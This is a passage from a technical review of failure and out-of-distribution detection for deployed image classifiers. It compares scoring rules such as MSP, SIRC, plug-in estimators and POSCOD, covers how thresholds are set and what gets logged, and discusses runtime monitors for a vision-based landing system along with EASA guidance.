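$$(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{known}}\,(1-q)\,C_{\text{wrong}} + \pi\,p_{\text{new}}\,C_{\text{new}} > (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{known}}\,q\,C_{\text{reject}}$$

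The left side is the expected cost of accepting and the right side that of rejecting. Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{known}}$ and collecting the terms in $1-q$ gives

$$(1-q(x)) + \beta\, g(x) > t, \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

with $\beta = \frac{\pi\, C_{\text{new}}}{(1-\pi)(C_{\text{wrong}}+C_{\text{reject}})}$ and $t = \frac{C_{\text{reject}}}{C_{\text{wrong}}+C_{\text{reject}}}$. The rule adds the chance of a mistake to a weighted density ratio and compares the sum with a fixed threshold.

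For example, if the penalty is 5 for accepting a wrong answer, 10 for accepting a new-class image and 1 for rejecting a correct answer, and 10% of images come from new classes, then $\beta$ is 0.185 and $t$ is 0.167. The table applies the rule to four invented images.

| Image | $1-q$ | $g$ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.03 | accept |
| Husky that could be a malamute | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.40 | reject |
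| Fox that looks like a dog to the classifier | 0.05 | 4 | 0.79 | reject |
| Slightly doubtful, slightly unusual dog | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.19 | reject |

A detector using only $q$ would accept the fox before the doubtful husky, and one using only $g$ would accept the doubtful husky. For the last image, neither the chance of a mistake (0.10) nor the weighted ratio (0.09) exceeds the threshold, but their sum does.

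Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form. They charge for rejecting any known image, including one that the classifier gets wrong, so their constants differ slightly:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-q(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,g(x) > c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for rejecting an image from a known class, $c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting one from a new class, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the penalty for accepting a wrong answer. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the best rule depends only on $q$, and thresholding MSP approximates it. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is zero, the best rule depends only on $g$, and the problem becomes new-class detection. With any other penalties, the best rule depends on both $q$ and $g$.

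Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, set the problem up differently. They require the system to accept at least a share $\rho$ of known images. Subject to that, they minimise a weighted sum of the error rate among accepted known images (weight $1-\alpha$) and the share of new images accepted (weight $\alpha$). The best score, where higher values mean reject, is

$$s(x) = (1-q(x)) + \frac{\alpha\,\rho}{1-\alpha}\, g(x)$$

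With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. The formula does not include the share of new images, which Franc and colleagues consider an advantage because that share is usually unknown and may change. But a team that wants to minimize total damage still needs to estimate that share to choose $\alpha$, because accepting 10% of new images does far more damage when new images are common.

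MSP cannot replace the sum, however well the classifier is trained. Suppose one image has a 49.5% chance of being a cat, 49.5% of being a dog and 1% of being a fox. For another, the chances are 0.5%, 0.5% and 99%. A cat-and-dog classifier divides its probability between the two classes it was trained on, so an ideal one gives both images an MSP of 0.5. Narasimhan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that MSP's rejections can differ from the best rule's at every threshold. Max-logit can also fail, because it too contains no information about the new classes.

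### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis proposed their combined score, SIRC, before either paper had derived the best rule. They designed it to keep MSP's ranking of known images and to intervene only when an image looks unfamiliar. With MSP as the main score and $s_2$ as a second score that tends to be lower for new classes, the formula is

$$s_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = -(1-\text{MSP})\left(1+e^{-b\,(s_2(x)-a)}\right)$$

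For $s_2$, they used either the length of the features or the negative of ViM's residual. They set $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $s_2$ on known images, so the method needs no images of new classes.

The second bracket multiplies $1-\text{MSP}$, the classifier's uncertainty. For an image with an average $s_2$, the factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical images almost exactly as MSP does. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and to 8.4 at five. If the detector accepts an image when the product is at most 0.3, a typical image needs an MSP of at least 0.71, while images three and five standard deviations below the mean need 0.85 and 0.96. The required MSP hardly changes among familiar images, where $s_2$ is high, but rises towards 1 as $s_2$ falls, so the boundary between accepted and rejected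 images on a graph of the two scores is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

This design limits the damage from a poor second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone did worse than chance, with an AUROC(correct, new) of 38%, but SIRC with the residual as its second score still reached 95.5%, compared with 95.8% for MSP.

The gains are also modest. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200 and the residual as $s_2$, SIRC raised the average AUROC(correct, new) over nine sources of new images from 91.0% to 92.6%, while AUROC(correct, wrong) fell by less than 0.2 points. Random noise accounts for more than 60% of the average gain, and noise and textures together account for about 85%. On near classes and iNaturalist, SIRC scored about 0.1 points below MSP. With feature length as $s_2$, the average gain was only 0.5 points.

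SIRC multiplies its terms instead of adding them as the best rule does, and this difference matters most for images that the classifier labels confidently. If a fox has an MSP of 0.9999 and an $s_2$ five standard deviations below the mean, its product is about 0.0008. A typical cat with an MSP of 0.99 has a product of about 0.01, so SIRC would reject the cat before the fox. The best rule rejects any image with a large enough density ratio, whatever its MSP.

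### Adding the scores

Narasimhan and colleagues' first method plugs existing scores into the best rule. MSP replaces $q$, and a score designed to detect new classes replaces $1/g$. They call the method black-box because it works with any two such scores and requires no new training. They prove that it performs nearly as well as the best rule if both substitutes are accurate.

Scores need to be much more accurate when they are added together than when a detector uses only one. Multiplying a score by ten would not affect a detector that used only that score, but in a sum it would give that score ten times the weight. Feature length and ViM's residual were not designed to estimate a density ratio, so there is no guarantee that they have the right scale.

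The table compares this plug-in method with SIRC when both use the same two scores. The measure is a version of AURC in which accepting an image from a new class is weighted three times as heavily as accepting a wrong answer. Half of the test images came from new classes.

| Known and new images | MSP | SIRC, length | Plug-in, length | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
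| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.318 | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.270 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100, Textures | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet, Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| ImageNet, iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| ImageNet, OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |

With feature length as its second score, the plug-in method beat MSP on every CIFAR-100 test but lost to it on all eight ImageNet tests. With the residual instead, it beat MSP on five of the eight ImageNet tests, some by a wide margin, and lost on Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the losses to second scores that do not detect the images in those tests well. SIRC had smaller gains and losses relative to MSP.

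Franc and colleagues found that a sum can do much worse than MSP alone. They added the residual to MSP with the weight from their formula and tested the result on SSB-hard, a set of 980 classes from ImageNet-21K that are absent from ImageNet-1K. The weighted cost described earlier, averaged over all shares of known images accepted, was 27.5% for the sum, 17.5% for SIRC with the same residual and 17.4% for MSP alone.

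Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, correct the scale by learning it. They relabel the 5% of known images with the highest novelty scores as "reject", then fit a function that converts the novelty score into one more logit, so that a single softmax covers the known classes and rejection. They report lower error than the usual two-step method, which rejects images above a novelty threshold and classifies the rest. But the "reject" examples are all unusual images of known classes, so the learned scale will be right for real new classes only if their images resemble those examples.

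### The limit of training on known classes

No choice of scale fully solves this problem. Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on known-class images, however many, can find a rule close to the best SCOD rule with high probability for every possible kind of new class. Their proof extends an earlier result about OOD detection and covers every method that chooses between at least two different rejection rules.

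The earlier example, with known numbers around 0 and new ones around 2, shows why. The best rule in that example rejects large numbers, but if the new numbers were around −2, the best rule would reject small ones. A method that uses only the known examples produces the same rule in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

Under the theorem, MSP, SIRC or KNN may still work on foxes, but their success depends on an assumption about new classes, such as that their features are short or lie far from those of the training images. No one can confirm this assumption from known images. Earlier experiments fit this, since ViM did very well on noise but worse than MSP on near classes.

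### Learning from deployment images

A deployed system receives a mixture of unlabelled images from known and new classes. Both papers use such a mixture to estimate the density ratio.

Narasimhan and colleagues train the classifier as usual and add an output that learns to tell the training images from the "wild" mixture. This output estimates the ratio of how common an image is in the mixture to how common it is in the training data. The ratio differs from $g$ because the mixture also contains known images. To correct for this, they use a set of images that are certain to show known classes. No new class could have produced these images, so their ratio equals the share of known images in the mixture.

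When 10% of the wild images were new and came from the same source as the new test images, the method beat MSP on all seven CIFAR-100 tests. On Textures, for example, it scored 0.218 to MSP's 0.402, where lower is better. When the wild images came from a different source, the result depended on how well they matched the test images. A system trained with varied photographs from Open Images scored 0.315 on house numbers, barely better than MSP's 0.321. Small differences in these tests may be chance, because MSP does not use the wild images, yet it scored 0.392 on one set of resized scenes in one experiment and 0.291 in another.

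Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate model to tell known images from the mixture. An ordinary sigmoid output is wrong for this task, because it can rise to 1. Suppose there are 100 known training images and 100 unlabelled ones, of which 50 are also known. Even a perfectly typical image then has only a 100 in 150 chance, or 67%, of coming from the training set. POSCOD therefore adds a constant $a$ that limits the output:

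$$P(\text{training set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+|a|+e^{\theta\cdot h+\theta_0}}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.5 and the limit is 1/1.5. POSCOD learns $a$ along with the weights $\theta$ and the constant $\theta_0$, and can calculate the share of new images in the mixture from $a$. The formula is exact if the features of known and new images form two Gaussian distributions of the same shape. Otherwise, the developer has to check how well it fits.

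The table gives the average weighted cost in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a mixture in which half the images came from new classes. SIRC's second score in this test was GradNorm, which is based on the network's gradients.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 | 12.26 | 11.05 |
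| SIRC, MSP and GradNorm | 17.00 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| POSCOD, full rule | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

This is strong evidence for the additive form of the rule. The density ratio alone was worse than MSP on four of the five sets, but adding the two cut MSP's cost by 41% to 64%. But when Franc and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ to 0.1, so that new classes mattered little, SIRC with POSCOD's ratio did about as well as the additive rule on SSB-hard and slightly better on NINCO.

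The size of POSCOD's margin over MSP is less informative, because POSCOD had seen unlabelled examples from the collections it had to detect and MSP had not. For these five sets, Franc and colleagues used half of the new-class images to train the density ratio and the other half to test it. Having such examples is realistic for a camera that keeps photographing the same few unlisted species, but not for the first appearance of an unexpected animal.

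POSCOD also needs images from new classes to be fairly common in the mixture. When their share fell from 50% to 10%, its cost rose to 17.2% on SSB-hard, where new classes are hard to distinguish from known ones. This was almost the same as MSP's cost. On iNaturalist and Textures, POSCOD's cost stayed low, at 4.5% and 5.5%. Franc and colleagues expect the method to fail as the share approaches zero.

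POSCOD did poorly when the new classes resembled the known ones, even in an evenly mixed sample. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the new ones, its cost was 8.9%, compared with 6.7% for MSP and 5.4% for KNN. But on house numbers, POSCOD reduced the cost from 4.6% to 0.4%. Tuning the weight of the density ratio on the CIFAR-100 test images would have lowered POSCOD's cost there to 5.1%, so a wrong scale explains much of the failure.

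### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues accept an image only if its new-class score and its confidence score each pass a separate threshold. On a graph of the two scores, the accepted images fill a rectangle, whereas the best rule separates accepted from rejected images with a sloping line. The slightly doubtful, slightly unusual dog could therefore pass both thresholds even though the sum of its two risks is too high.

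To evaluate such systems, they extend two familiar measures to double scoring (DS). The first, DS-F1, combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, with recall, the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test has 100 known and 100 new images, and the system accepts 70 known images it classifies correctly, 5 it misclassifies and 15 new images. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100 and F1 is 74%. DS-F1 is the highest F1 any pair of thresholds reaches. DS-AURC, the second measure, is the area under a risk-coverage curve, where coverage counts only known images. At each coverage level, the curve uses the lowest risk any pair of thresholds achieves.

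Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse, because the second score's threshold can always be set to accept every image. Li, Sha and colleagues prove this and also list "double scoring consistently outperforms single scoring" as their first experimental finding. Since the proof already guaranteed the direction of that finding, only the size of the gain is evidence.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding a second score raised F1 only slightly. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best second score raised F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% with near classes and from 57.0% to 59.2% with far ones. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the gains were 0.15 and 0.55 points. Even these figures are optimistic, because the thresholds are chosen using the test labels.

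In a separate experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the new classes and then applied them to a test with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. Double scoring was still 1.6 points better than MSP, but the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so the poorly fitting thresholds lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

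The study also retested SIRC and the plug-in method as single scores, using ordinary AURC. With the residual and near classes, the AURC values on CIFAR-100 (multiplied by 1,000) were 198.9 for SIRC, 199.3 for the plug-in method and 202.6 for MSP. On ImageNet, they were 245.2, 245.5 and 241.4. Both methods did slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet. The plug-in method did not repeat the large wins from its original tests, but those tests used different networks and a different penalty for accepting new images.

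### Better scores or a better classifier?

Li, Sha and colleagues also propose SURE+, a method for training the classifier. Like Zhu and colleagues' method, it aims for flat minima, using a newer form of sharpness-aware minimization and a moving average of the network's weights. It also uses RegMixup and RegPixMix, which train the network on blended and distorted images alongside ordinary ones.

Their results can be used to separate the effect of training from the effect of a second score. The table gives DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large pretrained transformer.

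| Training and scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP only | 202.4 | 367.6 | 168.3 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary, MSP and ReAct | 199.6 | 331.4 | 146.4 | 39.3 |
| SURE+, MSP only | 173.5 | 314.0 | 156.0 | 38.1 |
| SURE+, MSP and ReAct | 169.0 | 284.4 | 144.7 | 31.6 |

On CIFAR-100 with near classes, nearly all the improvement comes from training. SURE+ alone lowers DS-AURC by 29 points and ReAct alone by 3. With far classes, training still contributes more, but ReAct alone lowers DS-AURC by 36 points. On ImageNet with near classes, ReAct helps more, lowering it by 22 points compared with 12 for SURE+. That result goes against the paper's general conclusion that second scores bring only marginal benefits for near classes. It fits the earlier finding that max-logit clearly beat MSP on ImageNet-OOD for a very large pretrained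 transformer.

These figures probably overstate how much ReAct would help in practice. The researchers chose its settings using validation images from both known and new classes, and DS-AURC is calculated with the best thresholds at every coverage. A team without examples of new classes could not choose settings or thresholds this way.

Part of the gain from SURE+ comes from higher accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7% on CIFAR-100. The lowest DS-AURC possible with a perfect ordering depends only on accuracy, and it fell from about 28 to 18. Higher accuracy therefore directly explains about 10 points of the 29-point improvement with near classes. The rest comes from better ordering and from having fewer errors to misplace.

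With far classes, the gain for MSP depended on RegPixMix. Without it, the recipe had a DS-AURC of 368.0, no better than ordinary training, although accuracy had already reached 80.8%. Another training method, CutMix, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% but worsened DS-AURC with near classes from 202 to 258. A team choosing between the classifiers with and without CutMix by accuracy alone would pick the CutMix classifier, whose errors and new-class images are harder to reject.

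## What does this mean for a deployed classifier?

The best detection score for a deployed classifier depends on how the system will work. Before comparing scores, the team has to decide what will happen to flagged images, which mistakes would do the most damage and what unfamiliar images to expect. It can then choose a score, set a threshold and decide what to record.

### What happens to a flagged image?

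A flag helps only if there is something more reliable than the classifier's answer to fall back on. In a wildlife project, a person can look at the photograph. If a detector flags 800 images a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes almost four and a half hours a day. If the project can spare only two hours a day, its detector can flag at most 360 images.

There is no time for this while an aircraft is landing, so its system has to ignore the flagged image, rely on other instruments or hand control to the pilot. Each false alarm then makes the system unavailable when it would have been right. If the fallback is slow or risky, false alarms can do more harm than the errors the detector prevents.

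### Which errors cost most?

Suppose a deployed classifier receives 10,000 images a day, in the same mix as the earlier batch. It classifies 9,405 correctly and 495 wrongly, and the other 100 belong to new classes. The team compares two detectors, each with a threshold that flags 5% of the correct answers. Detector A catches 60% of the wrong answers and 50% of the new-class images, while detector B catches 45% and 70%. All the rates in this example are invented.

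| Group | Images a day | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,405 | 470 | 470 |
| Wrong | 495 | 297 | 223 |
| New | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| **Failures caught** | **595** | **347** | **293** |

B is much better at finding new classes but misses 302 failures a day, compared with 248 for A. If all failures are equally harmful, the team should choose A.

B becomes the better choice when new classes are common enough. Let $e$ be the error rate on known classes, $\pi$ the share of images from new classes, and $r$ the damage from a missed new-class image relative to a missed wrong answer. A catches 15 percentage points more of the wrong answers and B catches 20 points more of the new images, so the two are equally good when

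$$0.15\,e\,(1-\pi) = 0.20\,r\,\pi \quad\text{or}\quad \pi = \frac{0.15\,e}{0.15\,e + 0.20\,r}$$

The break-even share is 3.6% when the error rate is 5% and the costs are equal. The table shows how this share changes with the costs and the error rate.

| Damage from a missed new image, relative to a missed wrong answer | 1% error rate | 5% error rate | 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.5% | 7.0% | 23% |
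| The same | 0.7% | 3.6% | 13% |
| Four times as much | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Ten times as much | 0.07% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

In the example, new classes make up 1% of the images, so B is better if a missed new-class image does more than about 3.7 times as much damage as a missed wrong answer. The team can use this result without measuring the damage exactly, because it only has to judge whether the true ratio is clearly above or below 3.7.

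Some wrong answers on known classes can also do more harm than others. A skin-lesion classifier that labels a cancer "benign" may delay treatment, while the opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The team can account for this by setting a stricter threshold for "benign" answers than for "cancer" answers.

### Which shifts should the team expect?

Covariate shift can change the choice of detector even if no new classes appear. If a new camera raises the error rate from 5% to 20%, the break-even share at equal costs rises from 3.6% to 13%, because the extra errors are all on known classes, where A does better. This assumes both detectors keep their catch rates on the new camera's images, which the team would have to check.

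When a team can foresee a shift, it should first use images of that shift to improve the classifier. It can train on some of the images and keep the rest to test the classifier and detector. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* points out that developers would normally add examples of a known threat to the training data. A monitor is mainly for the threats they did not foresee.

### Which score should the team start from?

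For failure detection, MSP is the sensible starting point if the team computes the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. If very unusual images are likely, the team can also test SIRC, which only slightly changes the ranking among familiar images. A team that wants to find new classes for their own sake should compare scores designed for that purpose, such as max-logit and ViM.

The team should then compare the candidates on its own labelled images at thresholds that flag the same share of correct answers. In a random sample of 2,000 images from the example, the classifier would get about 99 wrong, and about 20 would show new classes. On average, A would catch 59 of the wrong answers and B would catch 45. For the new-class images, the averages would be 10 for A and 14 for B, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

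Adding new-class images makes that comparison more reliable. For example, a wildlife project could use photographs of unlisted species from another forest. It should choose photographs that resemble those from its own cameras, and weight the results by the share of new-class images it expects in use.

### How should the team set the threshold?

A common rule sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary test images pass. Guérin and colleagues suggest that developers should not count misclassified images as normal data when they choose the threshold. In the example, A flags 767 known-class images, of which 470 were classified correctly and 297 were misclassified. If the team instead required 95% of all known-class images to pass, A could flag only 495 of them and would let more misclassified images through.

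The 95% rule also doesn't account for how many failures the detector misses. Suppose a looser threshold makes detector A flag 10% of correct answers instead of 5% and catch 60 more failures a day. This adds 470 unnecessary reviews a day, or about eight for each extra failure caught. The change is worthwhile if missing a failure is worse than doing eight unnecessary reviews and the reviewers have time for the extra work.

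Such a calculation requires images that show how the detector will behave in use. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested what happens without them. It used the same three datasets, two kinds of network and nine threats (new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks) as Guérin and colleagues, and the detectors again had to flag the classifier's errors. Combining each dataset and kind of network with each of four scores (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) gave 24 monitors.

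For each threat, the researchers set the threshold in four ways and tested each threshold on separate images. The first used only ordinary images. The other three added images of the same threat, of the other eight threats, or of all nine.

They chose each threshold to maximise one of two measures. One was F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are errors (precision) with the share of errors that the monitor flags (recall). The other was the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct answers that pass:

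$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

In early trials, the threshold chosen by F1 rejected every test image in 116 of 864 cases. This can happen when the images used to set the threshold contain many more errors than correct answers. With 80 errors and 20 correct answers, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 89%. A threshold that rejects 60 of the errors and only 4 of the correct answers is far more useful, but its F1 is 83%. The g-mean avoids this problem because rejecting everything makes the specificity zero, and therefore the g-mean zero. The main experiment still used F1, but only after balancing the two groups by repeating images from the smaller one.

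Thresholds worked best when they were set using ordinary images and images of the threat being tested. If the other eight threats were already included, adding the tested threat made no significant difference, because its images were too small a share of the total. Without examples of the tested threat, using ordinary images alone with the g-mean was better than adding the other threats and using balanced F1, because it gave a better g-mean on the test images and no significant difference in F1.

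A threshold set on a varied collection of threats can work poorly against a new one. In one case, a monitor using Mahalanobis distance on a CIFAR-10 classifier was tested against an adversarial attack. The other threats, which were used to set the threshold, included altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong. The scores of correct and wrong answers therefore spread much more widely than in the test. Optimising F1 made the monitor reject too much, and optimising the g-mean made it accept too much.

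These results come from statistical tests on rankings, so they show which approach tended to be better but not how many more errors it caught. The collection of other threats was also very broad, and the researchers suggest that examples from a narrower group, chosen to resemble the expected threat, might generalise better. For a forest camera, that could mean testing with rain, snow and a dirty lens but not adversarial attacks.

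The thresholds chosen with the g-mean also did better than the 95% rule on both F1 and the g-mean itself. But the g-mean implies a relative weight for missed failures and unnecessary flags that may not suit every team. In the example, one percentage point of recall is about 6 failures and one point of specificity is about 94 correct answers, so when recall and specificity are equal, the g-mean gives one missed failure the same weight as about 16 unnecessary flags. A team that knows how harmful each kind of error is should weight them accordingly instead.

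### What should the team log?

Checking only the flagged images shows the team how many flags were useful, but nothing about the failures the detector missed. The team should therefore also label a random sample of all images, flagged or not. Labeling 200 a day gives a sample of 1,400 after a week. If the true share of new classes is 1%, the estimate from such a sample will usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.5%, which is precise enough to show that the share is below the 3.6% at which B overtakes A at equal costs.

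For each image, the log should include the classifier's version, its logits, the score, the threshold and what the system did. With the logits, the team can later recalculate any score that depends only on them and see what another threshold would have flagged. Logits for 1,000 classes, stored as 64-bit numbers, take about 8 kilobytes per image, or 80 megabytes for 10,000 images. To recalculate scores such as KNN and ViM, the team also needs the features.

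The share of images flagged each day gives an early warning without any labels. If a detector that normally flags 8% of images begins to flag 15%, something has probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new kind of confident error would not affect it.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest a definition of out-of-distribution that suits this kind of monitoring. A set of images is out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. The definition doesn't apply to single images, so it can't replace a detector. But a team that labels a sample every week can use it to decide when the classifier needs retraining.

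### Monitoring a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the runway study described earlier, uses three monitors. They check the aircraft's position and angle (operating domain), the look of the image (OOD) and the network's internal values (model scope). The operating-domain monitor requires, for example, that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolling by no more than 10 degrees.

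The paper uses "OOD monitor" more narrowly than usual, only for methods that examine the input without using the network. It therefore classes MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and KNN as model-scope monitors. Model-scope monitors have to wait for the network to process an image, while the other two types can reject it before the network runs.

The table gives the study's results on ordinary test images. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of accepted results that are wrong.

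| Monitors | Errors caught, % of all images | Correct results rejected, % of all images | Errors missed, % of all images | Error rate among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 7.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 | 17.6% |
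| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 10.5 | 17.7% |

The three monitors together catch almost half of the errors, but the results they accept are only slightly more reliable than the full set. They reject 40.8% of all images and accept errors on another 10.5%. Rejecting the same number at random would leave errors on 12.0% of all images. The monitors' separate gains nearly add up when they are combined, which the paper takes as evidence that they complement one another. But the gains of unrelated monitors would nearly add up even if they rejected images at random.

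The monitors are deliberately simple, so more advanced ones may perform better. The study also counts a result as an error if the box that the network draws around the runway overlaps the true one by less than 70%, and a looser standard would count fewer errors. Even so, the researchers conclude that monitors that reject so many correct results are not ready for safety-critical use.

On corrupted images, the OOD monitor's rejection rate did not follow the network's error rate. With the mildest level of random noise, the network misclassified 31.9% of images, and the monitor rejected 99.8% of all images. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network misclassified 38.6% of images, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% and caught errors on 6.0%. The model-scope monitor caught about as many errors on the blurred images, at 6.2%.

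*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for something narrower than an error. Its vision transformer locates the four corners of a runway. The paper breaks the network's features into combinations of 512 basic patterns and calls a pattern "contentful" if it appears about equally often in images from four sources, two simulators and two satellite collections. It calls the other patterns "stylistic" because they probably reflect the look of one source. Contentful patterns account for about 82% of what the network's final layer relies on.

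Their monitor checks whether the patterns that indicate a runway are present. Using about 34 of the 512 patterns, it reached an AUROC of 96%. In this test, it had to flag crops with all four runway corners outside the frame and accept every image with a runway in view. The test therefore measures whether the monitor can detect that a runway is missing, but not whether it can detect when the network puts the corners in the wrong place.

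According to Valentin and colleagues, misplacing the corners by more than two pixels during landing can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Half of the test images had an average error above 1.9 pixels. The mean error was 4.4 pixels because a minority of images had much larger errors, and a failure detector most needs to catch those images.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out what it expects of such systems in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. Developers should design a system to do the following:

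- indicate how confident it is in its output;
- check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, in both range and distribution;
- check that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits;
- check that its confidence stays at the level specified for operation.

The check on inputs is close to detecting unusual images, and the check on confidence is close to failure detection. EASA asks for both, so a developer can't satisfy these objectives with an OOD detector alone. In these objectives, EASA doesn't prescribe a score or specify how many errors a monitor may miss. Valentin and colleagues argue that EASA's guidance also calls for monitoring the network's internal representation of the situation, which their own method is designed to do.

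EASA also wants developers to record the results of these checks. Airlines can use the records to monitor safety in daily operation, developers to see whether inputs are drifting from the original design conditions, and investigators to study an accident.

The concept paper states that it is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA has based its formal rules on AI on it. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal in 2026 was to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

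### Better detection or better accuracy?

A detector can only withhold the classifier's answer, so a person or another system still has to supply the right one. It also misses every error whose score is above the threshold. In the invented example, 248 failures a day pass detector A, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct answers that also pass. A stricter threshold would catch some of these failures, but the team would have to flag nearly everything to catch the most confident ones.

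The next table compares two ways of reducing those 248 failures to 169. The team could improve detector A so that it catches 76% of wrong answers instead of 60%, or keep the detector as it is and reduce the classifier's error rate on known classes from 5% to 3%. In both cases, the detector still flags 5% of correct answers and half of the new-class images.

| | Current system | Better detector | More accurate classifier |
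|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 248 | 169 | 169 |
| Correct answers accepted | 8,935 | 8,935 | 9,123 |
| Images flagged | 817 | 896 | 708 |

Compared with the better detector, the more accurate classifier gives users 188 more correct answers a day and sends reviewers 188 fewer images. It makes fewer errors to begin with, whereas the better detector catches hidden errors that reviewers must then handle.

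This comparison assumes that the detector still catches 60% of the errors after the team retrains the classifier. The remaining errors may be harder to detect, as they were with CutMix. In this example, retraining would no longer reduce missed failures if the detector caught only a third of the remaining errors. A team should compare classifiers by how many failures get past the detector as well as by accuracy.

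However accurate the classifier is on known classes, it will mislabel the 50 new-class images that pass the detector each day. Adding classes for animals that appear repeatedly will help, but the team will still need a detector for rare or unexpected ones. The team also has to set the threshold again after any retraining, because the new classifier will give different scores and make different mistakes.
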